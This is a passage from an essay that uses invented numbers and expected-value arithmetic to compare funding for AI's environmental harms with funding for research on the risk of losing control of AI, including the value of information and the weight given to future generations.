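Ranking the two risks can make guesses look more precise than they are, and it can divide people who might otherwise cooperate. Spotlight PA (2026) describes the opposition to data centres as a series of distinct fights, which one person may join because of light pollution and another because of existential fears about AI. Asking them to agree on a ranking could break up a useful alliance. Campaigners therefore have a reason to be tactful, but a body that spends public money should still explain its choices.

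### A comparison with invented numbers

A simple example shows what a ranking depends on. All of its starting numbers are invented. Suppose that AI's environmental damage is certain to kill 1 million people, and that loss of control has some probability $p$ of killing all 8 billion people alive. The expected deaths are equal when

$$p \times 8 \times 10^9 = 10^6, \qquad p = 0.0125\%.$$

If $p$ is 1%, loss of control causes 80 million expected deaths, 80 times as many as the environmental damage. Someone who ranks threats by expected harm would put loss of control first.

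Now suppose that one unit of effort, such as a grant of a fixed size, can remove 10% of the environmental harm or 0.1% of the risk from loss of control. The lives it saves on average are

$$10\% \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 100{,}000 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.1\% \times 80{,}000{,}000 = 80{,}000.$$

The environmental work now comes first, even though the environmental harm is 80 times smaller. Both rankings are correct, because they answer different questions.

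The table shows how much each number would have to change, with the others held fixed, for research on loss of control to save more lives than the environmental work.

| Input | Value in the example | Order reverses if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from environmental damage | 1 million | below 800,000 |
| Share of that harm that one unit removes | 10% | below 8% |
| Probability that loss of control kills everyone | 1% | above 1.25% |
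| Share of that risk that one unit removes | 0.1% | above 0.125% |

None of these changes is large. Estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction or a similar catastrophe range from the superforecasters' 0.38% to Ord's 10%. If we use these figures instead of 1%, the research would save about 30,000 lives at the low end and 800,000 at the high end. The share of the risk that research removes is at least as uncertain, since nobody has measured it. The environmental figures are easier to check, but the harm could easily turn out 20% smaller than expected.

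Uncertainty about the probability also creates a third option, which is to find out more before choosing. Suppose that the 1% is an average of two equally likely possibilities, 0.1% and 1.9%. The research would then save either 8,000 lives or 152,000. Without knowing which, a funder should pay for the environmental work and save 100,000. A funder who could learn the true probability first would choose the environmental work in one case and the research in the other, saving on average

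$$\frac{100{,}000 + 152{,}000}{2} = 126{,}000.$$

The information is worth 26,000 lives, but recording the probability only as 1% would hide that benefit. This is the best argument for keeping measured and inferred risks distinct when comparing them.

The example also shows that ranking one risk higher doesn't mean all the money should go to it. If each unit of environmental work removes 10% of the remaining harm, the first three units save 100,000, 90,000 and 81,000 lives. A fourth would save 72,900, fewer than a first unit of research on loss of control. If each unit of research removes 0.1% of the remaining risk, research would remain the better use of money for about 90 units. Using the same numbers, a funder with three units would therefore spend them all on environmental work, while a funder with fifty would spend most of them on research.

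Counting future generations changes the result much more. Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from being born. If those people count as much as people alive today, adding only 2 billion of them is enough to make the two options equal:

$$0.1\% \times 1\% \times (8 + 2) \times 10^9 = 100{,}000.$$

About 2 billion people are now born every 15 years. If the future would otherwise contain 100 billion people, one unit of research saves about 1.08 million lives on average, more than ten times as many as the environmental work. Research would still save more lives if it removed only 0.01% of the risk.

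Environmental damage can also harm future generations. If it killed a million people in each of the next eleven generations, and one unit of effort prevented a tenth of those deaths, environmental work would save slightly more lives than work on loss of control. The ranking would also change if the damage had about a 1 in 11,000 chance of causing extinction and the same effort cut that chance by a tenth. AI's proportional share of Ord's estimate for climate change was only about 1 in 100,000, so its direct emissions probably wouldn't change the ranking, though systemic environmental damage might.

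Some philosophers reject the premise that people who are never born count in this way, because nobody exists to suffer the loss. On that view, extinction would still kill 8 billion people, but the absence of later generations wouldn't make it worse. Two people could therefore agree on every probability in the example and on how well each kind of work succeeds, but still fund different things.
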